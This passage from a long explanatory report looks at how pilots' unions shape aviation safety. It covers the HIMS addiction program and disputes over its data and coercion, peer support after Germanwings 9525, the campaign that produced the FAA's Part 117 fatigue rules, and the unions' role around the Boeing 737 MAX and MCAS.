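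An ASAP committee is more likely to notice, because the airline's program can follow up with the pilot and require training. That is a good reason to have both systems, but the follow-up works only if the union's representative is willing to agree that a member needs help.

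## Peer programs for addiction, mental health and conduct

Immunity from punishment helps pilots who have made a mistake, but it does little for those who are ill. The FAA can ground pilots for illness even if they have broken no rule, and they may also lose much of their income.

Troy Merritt, an airline pilot, grounded himself in December 2022 because of depression and anxiety. He was off work for 18 months, lived on disability insurance, and paid about $11,000 for tests that his health insurance didn't cover. Reuters reported his case, according to *Human Intervention Motivation Study*, an unofficial copy of a Wikipedia article that leans toward critics of the FAA's medical system. The article also cites a 2023 study of more than 5,000 American and Canadian pilots, in which over half said they avoided health care because they were worried about losing their flying status.

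The FAA has also compared its medical records with those of the Department of Veterans Affairs. As a result, it investigated about 4,800 pilots and ordered 60 to stop flying. This suggests most of those investigated had nothing in their records that the FAA considered disqualifying.

A pilots' union can bargain for sick leave, disability pay and insurance that covers treatment. It can also find colleagues whom a frightened pilot will talk to before going to a manager. It can't guarantee that the airline will keep a sick pilot's job open or that the FAA will issue a medical certificate.

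Residential treatment for addiction is expensive, averaging $42,500 in a 2008 study. The National Academies' *Substance Misuse Programs in Commercial Aviation* (2023), a review that Congress ordered, found that often only pilots at major airlines with strong, supportive unions get the financial help they need.

### How HIMS works

Before 1974, airlines dismissed pilots with a diagnosed addiction. That year ALPA started the Human Intervention Motivation Study (HIMS) with a federal grant. HIMS began as a study, which explains its name, and is now a permanent program for getting pilots treated and back to work. ALPA says the program's designers wanted something that pilots would trust, that would not tarnish the profession's image, and that others would fund.

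The process can begin when a pilot comes forward or when a colleague, relative, manager or medical examiner reports a problem. The FAA can also demand an evaluation after an arrest. Random drug and alcohol tests account for only about 8% of the pilots who enter HIMS, so the program can't rely on testing to find the people who need it.

If the pilot denies the problem, colleagues may stage an intervention, describing what they have seen and urging the pilot to accept an evaluation. A clinician who knows the FAA's rules then evaluates the pilot. The FAA can call a pilot dependent on the basis of one sign, such as increased tolerance for alcohol, while the standard psychiatric manual requires at least two symptoms within a year.

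Airline pilots most commonly start with about 28 days of residential treatment, followed by weekly group therapy. A fellow pilot and a company representative monitor the pilot's recovery and write monthly reports. Most participants also attend a mutual support group, usually Alcoholics Anonymous.

When the team thinks the pilot is ready, a psychiatrist and a neuropsychologist examine him or her. They test memory, attention, reasoning and other abilities that heavy drinking can damage, and they see the pilot's complete treatment and FAA medical records. A specially trained medical examiner, who acts as the pilot's sponsor, assembles the results and sends them to the FAA.

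Substance dependence normally disqualifies a pilot unless there is evidence of recovery, including at least two years of abstinence. But the FAA's chief doctor, the Federal Air Surgeon, can grant an exception called a special issuance to a pilot who shows he or she can fly safely. The pilot can then return to the cockpit but must undergo random testing, continue therapy and meet with peer monitors. Under a plan the FAA approved in 2020, these requirements ease over at least seven years.

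### How well it works

HIMS has returned many pilots to work, but the number is uncertain. ALPA counted 1,200 by 1984 and claimed a 90% recovery rate. Around 2017, CBS News gave a total of 6,000 and reported that 80% of participants never relapsed. In June 2021 the Federal Air Surgeon, Susan Northrup, put the total at about 12,000.

The last two figures can't easily both be right, because they would mean that HIMS had returned as many pilots in about four years as in the previous four decades. Yet *Human Intervention Motivation Study* describes slides from a 2021 program seminar that covered only 1,510 pilots over more than ten years.

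The same slides gave a relapse rate of 14% overall and 40% for pilots whose main problem was opioids. The program claimed on its website that 85% of participants stayed abstinent in the long term. For comparison, Wisdom's *Programs for Addressing Substance Use in the Airline Industry* gives a relapse rate of 40–60% after inpatient treatment for alcohol in general.

If the HIMS figures are accurate, they are impressive, especially because a program that tests people for years should detect relapses that other programs miss. But pilots have well-paid careers to return to, and they are supervised for years, unlike most patients. Some pilots in the database had also entered only recently, so they had little time to relapse. The published rate therefore doesn't show how much of the success is due to the treatment.

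A National Academies committee asked for the detailed HIMS data, but the FAA and ALPA both refused. The committee then proposed that ALPA analyze de-identified records on its behalf, and ALPA refused that too. ALPA cited confidentiality concerns and argued that its contract with the FAA restricted access to the database. Under the contract, the government owned the data, but the FAA wouldn't order their release. The FAA offered summary figures instead but never delivered them.

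The committee therefore had no source data from HIMS, and it concluded that the program's claims of success "could not be substantiated". That isn't evidence that HIMS fails, and the committee approved of its use of peer networks. But ALPA's explanation is weak, because the committee had offered a way to do the analysis without seeing any pilot's records. The FAA was at least as much to blame, and it still cited an 85% success rate in 2024.

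The committee also doubted that HIMS reaches most of the pilots who need it. The program treats roughly 1.5% of pilots, while its own unconfirmed estimate is that 8–12% have a substance use disorder, which would mean it reaches between an eighth and a fifth of those pilots. Some of the others may be getting treatment privately, and the estimate may be too high. But medical examiners identify a problem in only 0.5% of pilots at annual checks, while screening in the general population typically finds problems in more than 14% of people, so either pilots have far fewer problems or many of them are hiding them.

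### Complaints of coercion

A pilot can decline to enter HIMS but may not be able to fly again without it. Lynn Hankes, a doctor who ran a treatment center for pilots, told CBS News that threatening a pilot's wings, like threatening a doctor's stethoscope, is "a lot of leverage".

In its 2012 HIMS guidelines, quoted in *Human Intervention Motivation Study*, ALPA told monitors to "protect the program, not the pilot" and described the aim as moving pilots from "coerced sobriety" to choosing abstinence. Passengers may find the instruction to monitors reassuring, because the union doesn't want its volunteers to cover for a pilot who is drinking. A wrongly diagnosed pilot would see it differently, since the union that normally defends members is helping to run the program.

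FLYING reported that Michael Tallon, a former United captain, sued United, ALPA and a medical examiner, alleging that they pressured him into addiction treatment after a head injury, without any diagnosis of alcohol dependence. Other pilots have won compensation. In 2025 a Florida jury awarded $513,000 to a pilot whose HIMS examiner had attributed another man's positive blood test to him. United also paid $305,000 to settle a case over a Buddhist pilot whom it had required to attend Alcoholics Anonymous.

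Defenders of HIMS generally argue that the pressure works rather than denying it. Hankes said other patients do worse because their doctors lack the same leverage. ALPA's *HIMS Advanced Topics Seminar Brings Program Administrators Together* quotes Craig Ohmsieder, a Spirit first officer who chaired ALPA's HIMS committee, thanking colleagues for doing "for me what I couldn't do for myself". Addiction can impair a person's judgment about needing help, so this is a reasonable defense of pressing an addicted pilot to accept treatment, but it doesn't address the objection of a pilot who says the diagnosis was wrong.

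Pilots for HIMS Reform wants independent reviews of disputed medical decisions, fixed monitoring periods and objective criteria for easing them. The FAA accepted the group's petition for review in August 2026. AVweb's *FAA Accepts HIMS Reform Petition For Review* (2026) explained that this doesn't commit the agency to changing any rule. The Transportation Department's inspector general had begun a separate audit of the FAA's oversight of HIMS that March. An auditor with access to the database could settle some of the questions that the National Academies couldn't.

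### Professional standards and peer support

Most trouble between pilots is unrelated to illness. A captain may bully first officers, or two pilots may dislike each other so much that they stop communicating properly in the cockpit. Pilots' unions run professional standards committees to deal with such problems without involving management.

Suppose a first officer complains that a captain mocks anyone who questions a decision. A committee volunteer, also a pilot at the airline, calls the captain to hear the other side. The volunteer may persuade the captain to apologize or to behave differently on the next trip. The committee has no power to discipline anyone, and it does not tell the airline about the conversation. Managers can also send it disputes they would rather not turn into disciplinary cases.

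Union conduct committees are useful for safety because a first officer who is afraid of a captain may not point out a mistake. The first officer may be unwilling to report a colleague to the chief pilot but willing to call a union volunteer. But a captain can promise to change and then carry on as before. Privacy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how often the committees succeed.

Peer support lines use a similar approach for personal trouble, such as a divorce, a death in the family or depression. ALPA has Pilot Peer Support, and the Allied Pilots Association has Project Wingman. The person who answers is a pilot trained in peer support, not a therapist, and can listen or suggest professional help.

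Pilots have to list recent visits to health professionals on the FAA's medical application, with the dates and reasons. Talking to a volunteer who is also a pilot isn't a medical visit, so they don't have to report it. That makes the first call much less frightening. But volunteers can't diagnose or treat an illness, and some callers will need a doctor.

### Germanwings Flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and deliberately flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

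Lubitz had severe depression during his training, and his symptoms returned some months before the crash. French investigators found that he had seen several doctors, one of whom recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. None of the doctors alerted the authorities, and Lubitz told neither his airline nor an aviation medical examiner.

The investigators thought he had probably feared losing his career. They also cited the lack of insurance against lost income, and German rules that didn't make clear when a danger to the public should override a patient's privacy. They recommended clearer rules on when doctors should break confidentiality, and peer support groups that pilots and their families could approach in confidence.

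European Union rules that took effect in February 2021 require airlines to give pilots access to a support program that does not punish them for seeking help. Airlines must also arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for them. The assessment may find some unsuitable candidates, but it can't predict an illness that develops years later. The support program remains available throughout a pilot's career.

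A peer probably would not have stopped Lubitz, who had already ignored medical advice. The better argument for peer support is that it might reach other pilots before they become so ill.

### Horizon Air Flight 2059 and US reform

American rules began to loosen in 2010, when the FAA ended a nearly 70-year ban on pilots taking antidepressants. The agency still allowed only certain drugs and required at least 12 months of successful treatment.

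On October 22, 2023, Joseph Emerson, an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot, was riding in the cockpit jumpseat of Horizon Air Flight 2059 when he tried to pull the handles that cut off fuel to the engines in case of fire. The crew stopped him and landed safely in Portland, Oregon, with more than 80 people aboard. Emerson told police that he had been depressed and had taken psychedelic mushrooms about two days earlier.

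The next month the FAA announced an advisory committee on mental health, which included ALPA. In its April 2024 report, the committee called fear of losing a medical certificate "the most prevalent and serious barrier" to seeking help. It recommended ways for pilots to disclose a condition without punishment, less demanding rules on reporting talk therapy, and wider use of peer support.

The House of Representatives unanimously passed the Mental Health in Aviation Act in September 2025. The bill would require the FAA to carry out the committee's recommendations within two years. ALPA and the airlines' trade association supported it, but Pilots for HIMS Reform objected that it would not address the problems with HIMS. A Senate version followed in November and included $15 million a year to add medical examiners.

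*Pilots Hide Things From Their AME and Congress Just Admitted Why* (Darragh, 2026) reports that the Senate unanimously passed two bills in late September 2026 on how the FAA handles mental health and medications. Pilots still have to follow the FAA's current rules until a new law or the agency changes them.

The FAA also needs to process cases faster. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Whistleblower Disclosure Highlights FAA Medical Certification Backlogs and Airspace Safety Concerns* (May 2026) described significant delays in the FAA's medical reviews that affected hundreds of certificate holders. Such delays can prevent healthy pilots from working or allow unfit pilots to keep flying.

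The FAA planned to survey 51,907 airline transport pilots by October 2026 about what makes reporting difficult, and expected about a third to reply. Pilots who have hidden an illness from the FAA may be especially reluctant to respond, so the survey could understate the problem.

### When to break a confidence

Lubitz's doctors kept his condition private, and 149 other people died. Even so, requiring every doctor and peer volunteer to report a pilot who seems unwell would lead many pilots to say nothing, and their colleagues would have less chance of persuading them to stop flying.

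Confidentiality is most useful early, when treatment could keep a pilot's problem from becoming dangerous. It endangers the public when somebody knows that a pilot is unfit and the pilot intends to keep flying. A peer can often prevent this by persuading the pilot to call in sick, without telling the airline why. This is easier when the pilot has paid sick leave.

If the pilot refuses, the volunteer should tell someone who can ground the pilot. The program should explain this exception before the pilot confides in anyone. Some pilots will say less as a result, but a volunteer who had promised absolute secrecy would have to let a dangerous flight depart.

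## Fatigue and duty hours: the campaign that led to Part 117

Paid sick leave lets ill pilots avoid flying, but healthy pilots can also be unfit to fly after a long day or too little sleep. Airlines save money when pilots work longer days, and unions have argued with them over hours since the 1930s, when Decision 83 limited flying to 85 hours a month.

In 1954 American Airlines adopted a policy of scheduling pilots for more than eight hours of flying in a day. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) called a strike, which lasted from July 31 until August 25, when the two sides agreed to negotiate limits on flight time. American's pilots struck again in December 1958, for three weeks, over flight hours and daily duty. These details come from ALPA, which doesn't report American's side of either dispute. A strike at American could directly change hours only at that airline, so limits for every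 airline had to come from the government.

### Gaps in the federal rules

Before Part 117, the FAA had last revised its limits on pilots' hours in 1985, according to a Federal Register notice (2014). The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), which sets out and explains the rule that became Part 117, describes serious gaps in the older limits.

Pilots could in effect work up to 16 hours a day, regardless of when they started. The rules called for nine hours of rest, but airlines regularly shortened it, and pilots spent some of the remaining time traveling to and from hotels. Under the rules for charter flights, a pilot who flew for nine hours in a fairly short day had to rest for at least 16 hours afterwards, while one who worked a 16-hour day with less flying needed only nine hours of rest.

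Airlines could also exceed the limits by adding a flight without passengers or cargo, such as one to move an aircraft, because different rules covered those flights. The NTSB objected to this practice in 1995, after a DC-8 crashed in Kansas City while trying to take off on three engines for a maintenance flight. All three crew members died. They had recently flown a demanding round trip to Europe, and the airline had repeatedly interrupted the captain's last rest period.

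In December 1995 the FAA proposed new limits. The NTSB, NASA, ALPA and the Allied Pilots Association (APA) said the limits would improve safety. Many airline industry groups objected that the FAA lacked the safety data to justify the change and that it would cost too much. The agency never finished the rule and withdrew the proposal as outdated in November 2009, as the FAA (2010) recounted when it tried again.

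### Colgan Air Flight 3407

On February 12, 2009, a turboprop flown for Continental by the regional airline Colgan Air crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had responded wrongly to a stall warning. He had spent the previous night in a crew room at Newark airport, and the first officer had traveled overnight from Seattle to start work there. The NTSB thought fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but it couldn't determine how much fatigue contributed to the crash. It did not name fatigue as a cause, but it recommended that the FAA do more about it.

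The Colgan crash was a weaker argument for limiting duty hours than an earlier crash that had led to no new limits. In October 2004, a Corporate Airlines commuter plane hit trees short of the runway at Kirksville, Missouri, killing both pilots and 11 of the 13 passengers. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had likely contributed, citing the crew's short overnight rest, early start, number of flights and long day, all of which a rule could change. In the Colgan crash, much of the problem was instead where the pilots had spent the night.

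Relatives of the Colgan victims made the political difference. They formed a group, the Families of Continental Connection Flight 3407, and lobbied in Washington for stricter rules on pilots' training and rest. Unions had been asking for new rest rules for years, but legislators could discount their requests because the unions, unlike the families, also stood to gain jobs.

In August 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to propose limits based on "the best available scientific information" within 180 days and to issue a final rule within a year. The same law led to the 1,500-hour rule on pilots' experience. ALPA says it worked with Congress on the law.

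The families deserve only part of the credit, because the FAA had begun work on a new rule in June 2009. Its new administrator, Randy Babbitt, was a former president of ALPA, which may have helped. But the agency had also begun work in the 1990s, and without a deadline from Congress it didn't finish.

### The 2009 committee and the final rule

The FAA formed an advisory committee of pilots, airlines and sleep scientists, which ALPA co-chaired. The committee began on June 24, 2009, and delivered its report on September 9. It compared fatigue rules in Britain, the European Union and elsewhere, but its union and airline members disagreed on how long a pilot's workday should be. Each side proposed its own limits, and the FAA based its first draft on the unions' more cautious version.

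The committee's members did agree on jet lag. Sleep specialists told them that the body adjusts to a new time zone by about an hour a day, which implied that an American pilot would need at least five days to adjust to Europe. All the members rejected this and decided, from their own experience, that a layover of 30 to 36 hours could be enough. The FAA chose 36. A realistic adjustment period would have made international schedules very hard to run, inconveniencing pilots as well as airlines. The unions later asked for a stricter definition of adjustment, without success.

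The FAA published its proposal in September 2010 and received more than 8,000 comments. It then raised most of the limits on the length of the working day. It also dropped a requirement that airlines' planned duty periods match the actual ones 95% of the time, which would have discouraged airlines from planning legal schedules they couldn't keep. The FAA published the final rule on January 4, 2012, about five months after Congress's deadline, and gave airlines two years to prepare.

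### What Part 117 requires

The rule separates flight time from the flight duty period. Flight time runs from when the aircraft first moves under its own power in order to fly until it comes to rest after landing. The flight duty period runs from when the airline requires the pilot to report for work that includes a flight until the pilot has parked the aircraft after the last flight, so it includes the hours between flights, which Decision 83 had left out.

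Both limits depend on when the pilot starts work, and the duty limit also depends on the number of flights. People are sleepiest between about 2 a.m. and 6 a.m., and takeoffs and landings are the most demanding parts of a flight. The table below compares two crews, each with two pilots who have adjusted to local time. Its limits come from the eCFR's *Table B to Part 117* and the rule's table of flight times, which ALPA reproduces.

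| | Starts at midnight | Starts at 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flight time | 8 hours | 9 hours |
| Maximum duty period, two flights | 9 hours | 13 hours |
| Maximum duty period, four flights | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| Maximum duty period, six flights | 9 hours | 11 hours |

Under Part 117, a crew that starts at 6 a.m. with four flights to make can work until 6 p.m. and spend up to nine of those 12 hours flying. A crew that starts at midnight with four flights must finish by 9 a.m. It can fly for up to eight hours, but it will probably never reach that limit, because preparing the aircraft and waiting between flights also use up the nine-hour duty period. The old rules could have allowed both crews to work for 16 hours.

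The limits change abruptly with start time. A pilot making four flights may work up to 10 hours when starting at 4:59 a.m., but up to 12 when starting a minute later. APA suggested a sliding scale, which the FAA rejected as too complicated. The longest ordinary duty period is 14 hours, for one or two flights starting between 7 a.m. and noon. APA and the Colgan families had wanted a maximum of 13.

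Airlines can extend a duty period by up to two hours when something unforeseen happens. They can also plan longer ones if they provide extra pilots and somewhere on board to sleep, with limits of 13 to 19 hours according to ALPA's *FTDT Calculator*. The limit is 30 minutes shorter for a pilot who hasn't adjusted to local time.

Before any flight duty period, the airline must give a pilot ten hours of rest, including the opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. Pilots must also have 30 consecutive hours off each week, up from 24. They can work no more than three nights in a row, or five if the airline gives them at least two hours to sleep each night.

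Further limits stop airlines from giving pilots the longest legal day every day. Pilots can be on duty for at most 60 hours in any seven days and 190 hours in any 28 days, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A pilot working 14-hour days would reach the weekly limit on the fifth day. The eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* caps flight time at 100 hours in 28 days and 1,000 hours in a year. That allows more flying in a month than Decision 83 did in 1934, but the newer rule also controls waiting time, night work and rest.

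### Fatigue calls

A pilot can get a legal rest period and still sleep badly. Part 117 therefore makes airlines and pilots jointly responsible for fatigue. The airline must provide enough time for sleep, and the pilot must use that time to sleep. Before each flight, pilots must state in writing that they are fit for duty. A pilot who is too tired must tell the airline, which then can't assign that pilot to fly. Pilots know this report as a fatigue call.

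The FAA had also wanted airlines to check pilots for fatigue and people to report any pilot they suspected of being too tired to fly. It abandoned both ideas because no objective test for fatigue existed. Pilots must therefore judge their own fatigue, although tired people often misjudge how tired they are. The FAA tried to address this problem mainly through training.

Pilots also have reasons to fly when they know they are tired. Three pilot groups, including APA, asked the FAA to prohibit airlines from retaliating against people who made fatigue calls. The agency refused, arguing that an airline may investigate why a pilot is tired and has "every right to take steps" if the pilot is to blame.

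This is reasonable for a pilot who stayed up all night at a party. But pilots who slept badly for no obvious reason may worry that a manager will blame them, and some will fly instead of calling in fatigued. In practice, their protection depends heavily on how the airline treats fatigue calls and what their union has negotiated.

Commuting is difficult for the same reason. Congress told the FAA to consider it after the Colgan crash, but Part 117 doesn't limit how far pilots may travel to work or when. A pilot who crosses the country overnight, as Colgan's first officer did, is responsible for arriving rested.

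Part 117 also lets an airline depart from the standard limits if it can use data from its own flights to show the FAA that another arrangement is at least as safe. ALPA and other unions wanted to be equal partners in these arrangements, as they are in ASAP. The airlines' main trade association wanted only the airline and the FAA to take part. The FAA said pilots' input was essential, but it wouldn't require an airline to suspend an arrangement when pilots' representatives objected. Unions therefore have less power over these arrangements than over ASAP, which requires their signature.

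### Sleep research and pilots' jobs

Like the 85-hour month, shorter duty days create jobs for pilots, so airlines could reasonably suspect that unions were using fatigue as a respectable argument for more hiring.

The FAA also had evidence from outside the unions. It cited a 2003 review by Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker of accidents in other kinds of work, which found that the risk in the 12th hour of a shift was more than double the risk in the eighth. A 2003 study by Jeffrey Goode compared the working hours of pilots who had accidents with those of pilots in general. Duty periods of 10 to 12 hours were 1.7 times as common in the accident group, and periods of 13 hours or more were more than 5.5 times as common. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, told the FAA that errors and injuries were 28% more common on night shifts than on day shifts.

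This research has weaknesses. The storms and mechanical trouble that often cause pilots' very long days are also dangerous in themselves, so Goode's figures may overstate the effect of fatigue. The FAA acknowledged that studies of truck drivers had found a slower rise in risk than Folkard and Tucker did. The agency's evidence that extra flights make pilots more tired came from pilots' reports of how they felt, not from measurements of how well they flew.

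Two sleep researchers, Gregory Belenky and Curtis Graeber, objected that there was "no scientific basis" for varying the limits by starting time. The FAA answered that people perform much worse at night. That justifies a shorter limit for night work but doesn't establish how much shorter it should be. At the regional airlines' request, Washington State University tested the proposed limits with computer models of fatigue and found that many of the daytime limits were stricter than necessary, so the FAA relaxed those for early-morning starts.

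The Cargo Airline Association submitted a report claiming that accidents became more common only after 15 hours on duty. However, its own proposal would have limited duty to 13 hours during the day and 11 at night.

The research supports the unions' main argument that very long days are dangerous and long nights are worse. It isn't precise enough to show whether a crew starting at 6 a.m. should stop after 12 hours or 13. In such cases, a union may prefer the lower limit partly because of its effect on jobs.

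Pilots did not always prefer lower limits on flying time. The association representing SkyWest's pilots asked for higher limits because it thought the proposed rule would hurt pilots at regional airlines. Part 117 allows nine hours of flying during the day, more than the eight hours ALPA went on strike to defend in 1954.

### The exclusion of cargo airlines

The FAA's 2010 proposal covered cargo pilots, but the final rule did not. Cargo airlines had argued that their crews flew fewer hours than passenger crews and could often sleep in good facilities while workers sorted the packages. They also pointed out that the crash of a cargo aircraft would mainly destroy property. The NTSB had praised the proposal for treating passenger and cargo pilots alike, since fatigue is the same whatever the aircraft carries.

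The FAA didn't claim that cargo pilots were less tired. It excluded them because of the cost:

| | Estimated cost | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger airlines (2012) | $390 million | $376–716 million |
| Cargo airlines (2012) | $306 million | $20–33 million |
| Cargo airlines, corrected (2014) | $452 million | $3–10 million |

Even for passenger airlines, the lower estimate of the benefits was slightly less than the cost. The FAA said that benefits it couldn't quantify made up the difference. For cargo airlines, the difference was far too large for such benefits to make up.

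The 2012 cargo estimate was the value of preventing one fatal crash, which varied with the number of crew members aboard. A cargo crash can do much more harm than this estimate reflects. The 2025 UPS crash in Louisville killed 12 people on the ground, although the evidence points to a broken part rather than fatigue. Counting such deaths would raise the benefits, but preventing one more crash would have to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to match the cost.

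Unions blamed politics for the exclusion of cargo operations from the rule. AIN's *Pilots Say Cargo Lobby Influenced FAA Fatigue Rule* (2012) reported their complaint that the cargo industry's lobbyists had more influence than they did. The Air Line Pilots Association attributes the exclusion to a last-minute change by the White House budget office. Lobbying may well have mattered, but the FAA's figures also gave the government a nonpolitical reason to leave cargo out.

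The IPA, the UPS pilots' union, challenged the rule in court on December 22, 2011, the day after the FAA announced it. While preparing its defense, the FAA found errors in its estimate of the costs for cargo airlines. It asked the court in May 2012 to pause the case, and a government research center reviewed the figures. The corrected analysis supported the IPA's argument even less than the original had.

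The legal dispute was over whether the FAA could consider costs. Congress had listed 12 matters for it to consider, including time zones, sleep research and commuting. Cost wasn't among them, and the IPA, ALPA and a Teamsters local argued that the FAA therefore had to ignore it. But Congress had added "any other matters the Administrator considers appropriate", and the FAA replied that this covered costs, which federal agencies had considered when making major rules since 1981.

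The D.C. Circuit ruled for the FAA in *Independent Pilots Association v. Federal Aviation Administration*. The court found that it was reasonable for the agency to consider costs and that its analysis was not arbitrary. It did not have to decide whether the old limits were safe for cargo pilots. The decision came on March 24, 2016, 17 days after oral argument and more than four years after the IPA sued.

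The unions also sought help from Congress. In April 2012 members of the House introduced the Safe Skies Act, which would have brought cargo pilots under the new rule, but it didn't become law. In December 2025 Part 117 still covered only passenger operations, according to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, so cargo pilots remained under the older limits.

Cargo airlines may adopt Part 117 voluntarily, but they can't choose it only for the flights where it suits them. The FAA expected them to settle the matter partly through collective bargaining. A cargo union that wants the same limits as passenger pilots may therefore have to give up something else, such as higher pay, to get them.

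### Fatigue since 2014

Part 117 very probably reduced fatigue on the schedules it shortened, because pilots on those schedules work fewer hours at night and have more time to sleep. But this is an inference from research from before the rule, and it is much harder to tell how much fatigue fell across the airlines as a whole.

Accidents are too rare to show whether Part 117 made flying safer. After the Colgan Air crash in February 2009, no US passenger airline had another as deadly until the collision near Washington in January 2025. But nearly five of those 16 years passed before the rule took effect in January 2014. Airlines also improved their training and safety programs during the 16 years.

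The number of fatigue calls is no better a measure than the number of ASRS reports, because both depend partly on how willing pilots are to come forward.

A better test would measure pilots' sleep and alertness on similar flights under the old and new limits. The cargo exclusion makes this possible because it left cargo pilots under the old rules. Researchers would have to compare flights at the same time of day, because cargo pilots do much more of their flying at night.

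## The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a version of the Boeing 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had not told airline pilots that this software existed, so their unions could not object to it.

### What the software did

Boeing announced the MAX in 2011, under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat farther forward on the wing, so the aircraft tended to pitch up when its nose was already high. If the nose gets too high, an aircraft can stall, meaning its wings no longer produce enough lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose automatically and made the MAX handle more like the older models.

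The MCAS software depended on a sensor that measures the angle at which air meets the wing. When the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down when nothing was wrong. If the pilots pulled the nose back up, MCAS could push it down again.

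In *Hearing of the House Subcommittee on Aviation* (2019), Daniel Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, APA, called MCAS a "single-point-of-failure design" whose only backup was the captain and first officer. But Boeing had kept MCAS out of those pilots' manuals. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, covers the removal of references to MCAS and blames the crashes partly on faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond.

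### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

Boeing had a commercial reason to say little about MCAS. It designed the MAX so that pilots who already flew the 737 could switch to it after a short computer course, without simulator training.

That appealed to airlines because pilots can't fly passengers while they train in a simulator. An airline that takes 8,000 pilots off the schedule for one day each loses 8,000 days of work. It also has to find the simulators, and in June 2019 no US airline had one for the MAX, according to Carey. If the old and new 737s were similar enough, an airline could also assign the same pilots to both.

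MCAS, a new system that could move the stabilizer without a command from the pilots, would have been a good argument for simulator training. Boeing had promised airlines that their pilots wouldn't need that training, and the promise was easier to keep if MCAS got little attention. Pilots' unions were well placed to argue for the training, since their members would have to handle a failure, but they didn't know about the system.

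### What the unions knew before the first crash

The Southwest Airlines Pilots Association (SWAPA) argued about the MAX for years before either crash. Its 2006 contract with Southwest listed the aircraft its members would fly, but the MAX did not yet exist. Southwest later bought 150 MAXs, apparently believing the contract covered them. The union disagreed, and its pilots refused to fly them.

About 800 pilots picketed Southwest's shareholder meeting over the issue in 2016, according to *Southwest Pilots Sued Boeing Because They Couldn’t Fly The 737 MAX*, on the travel blog View from the Wing. The union also sued Southwest that year. It then agreed to a new contract that explicitly required its members to fly the MAX, and it dropped the suit. Southwest put its first MAX into service in August 2017.

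The Southwest Airlines Pilots Association (SWAPA) had a public dispute about the MAX and some power to delay its use, which is more than most unions have with a new design. But the dispute was about the contract. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the union alleges that Boeing repeatedly told its executives that the MAX was safe, flew like the previous 737 and needed only computer-based training, and that Boeing didn't mention MCAS. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and no court has decided whether the alleged assurances were fraudulent.

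After the first crash, APA's pilots told Boeing that they hadn't known about MCAS either. Larry DeCelles could develop his compass theory about TWA Flight 260 because pilots already knew how such compasses could go wrong. Nobody at a union could develop a similar theory about MCAS, because the manuals didn't mention the software.

### Lion Air Flight 610 and the November meeting

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. A rescue diver died while searching for the victims.

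On November 27, Boeing officials met American's pilots at APA's headquarters in Fort Worth, Texas. *Boeing Forced to Answer 737 MAX Criticism From Pilots, Congress* (Wood, 2019) reported that the union had secretly recorded the meeting. In the recording, according to WCBI's *Audio reveals pilots confronting Boeing after deadly crashes*, a pilot says, "We flat out deserve to know what is on our airplanes," and a Boeing official replies, "I don't disagree." Another pilot, quoted by CBS News, called pilots "the last line of defense to being in that smoking hole."

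The pilots wanted urgent action, and Boeing resisted. TIME reported that Mike Sinnett, a Boeing vice president, said nobody had yet concluded that MCAS was the sole cause of the crash. That was true, but most crashes have several causes, and Boeing didn't need to show that MCAS was the only one before treating it as dangerous.

Boeing's other argument was better. One official said the company didn't want to "rush and do a crappy job" of the repair or to fix the wrong thing. Hurried changes to flight-control software can create new hazards. But the need to take time over the software didn't justify letting airlines keep flying the aircraft in the meantime.

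CNN (2019) reported that the official told the pilots the changes might come in as little as six weeks, which would have been early January. Boeing still hadn't delivered them by March.

APA had correctly identified the danger and taken it to the people who could fix it, but it could not make them act faster. On February 26, 2019, 12 days before the second crash, the union filed a federal records request, according to a Dallas Morning News report reposted on a forum as *Recording of Boeing officials and Allied Pilots Association (union) meeting Surfaces*. The union asked for records about the FAA's decision to update the MAX flight manual and for the agency's correspondence with American about approving the aircraft. The newspaper called the request an unusual step.

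The press did not report on the recording until May 2019, almost six months after the meeting. Earlier publication might have put more pressure on Boeing, but it might also have ended the union's private access to Boeing's engineers. The existence of MCAS was already public by the time of the meeting, so it is hard to know whether releasing the recording would have changed anything before the second crash.

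### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 and Congress

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa in clear weather, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA then grounded the MAX.

APA, which now had a much larger audience, released the recording. Federal prosecutors used grand jury subpoenas to seek documents about the MAX from both APA and SWAPA. On June 19 Carey testified to the House aviation subcommittee that Boeing had made three mistakes: the design of MCAS, the failure to tell pilots about it, and the lack of training for when it failed.

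He also asked whether the FAA was independent enough to audit manufacturers rigorously, and whether an aircraft's certification should eventually expire, since Boeing was still building new models under a 1967 designation. These questions went well beyond his members' pay, and legislators could examine them whether or not they trusted a union.

Carey's testimony helped publicize the problem, but the House committee uncovered far more than the unions could have. Unions can record meetings and file records requests, but they can't compel a company to hand over its internal messages, as Congress can. The committee's staff received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. Whistleblowers also came forward and criticized both the FAA's oversight and Boeing's lack of transparency.

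### The redesign, the checklist and training

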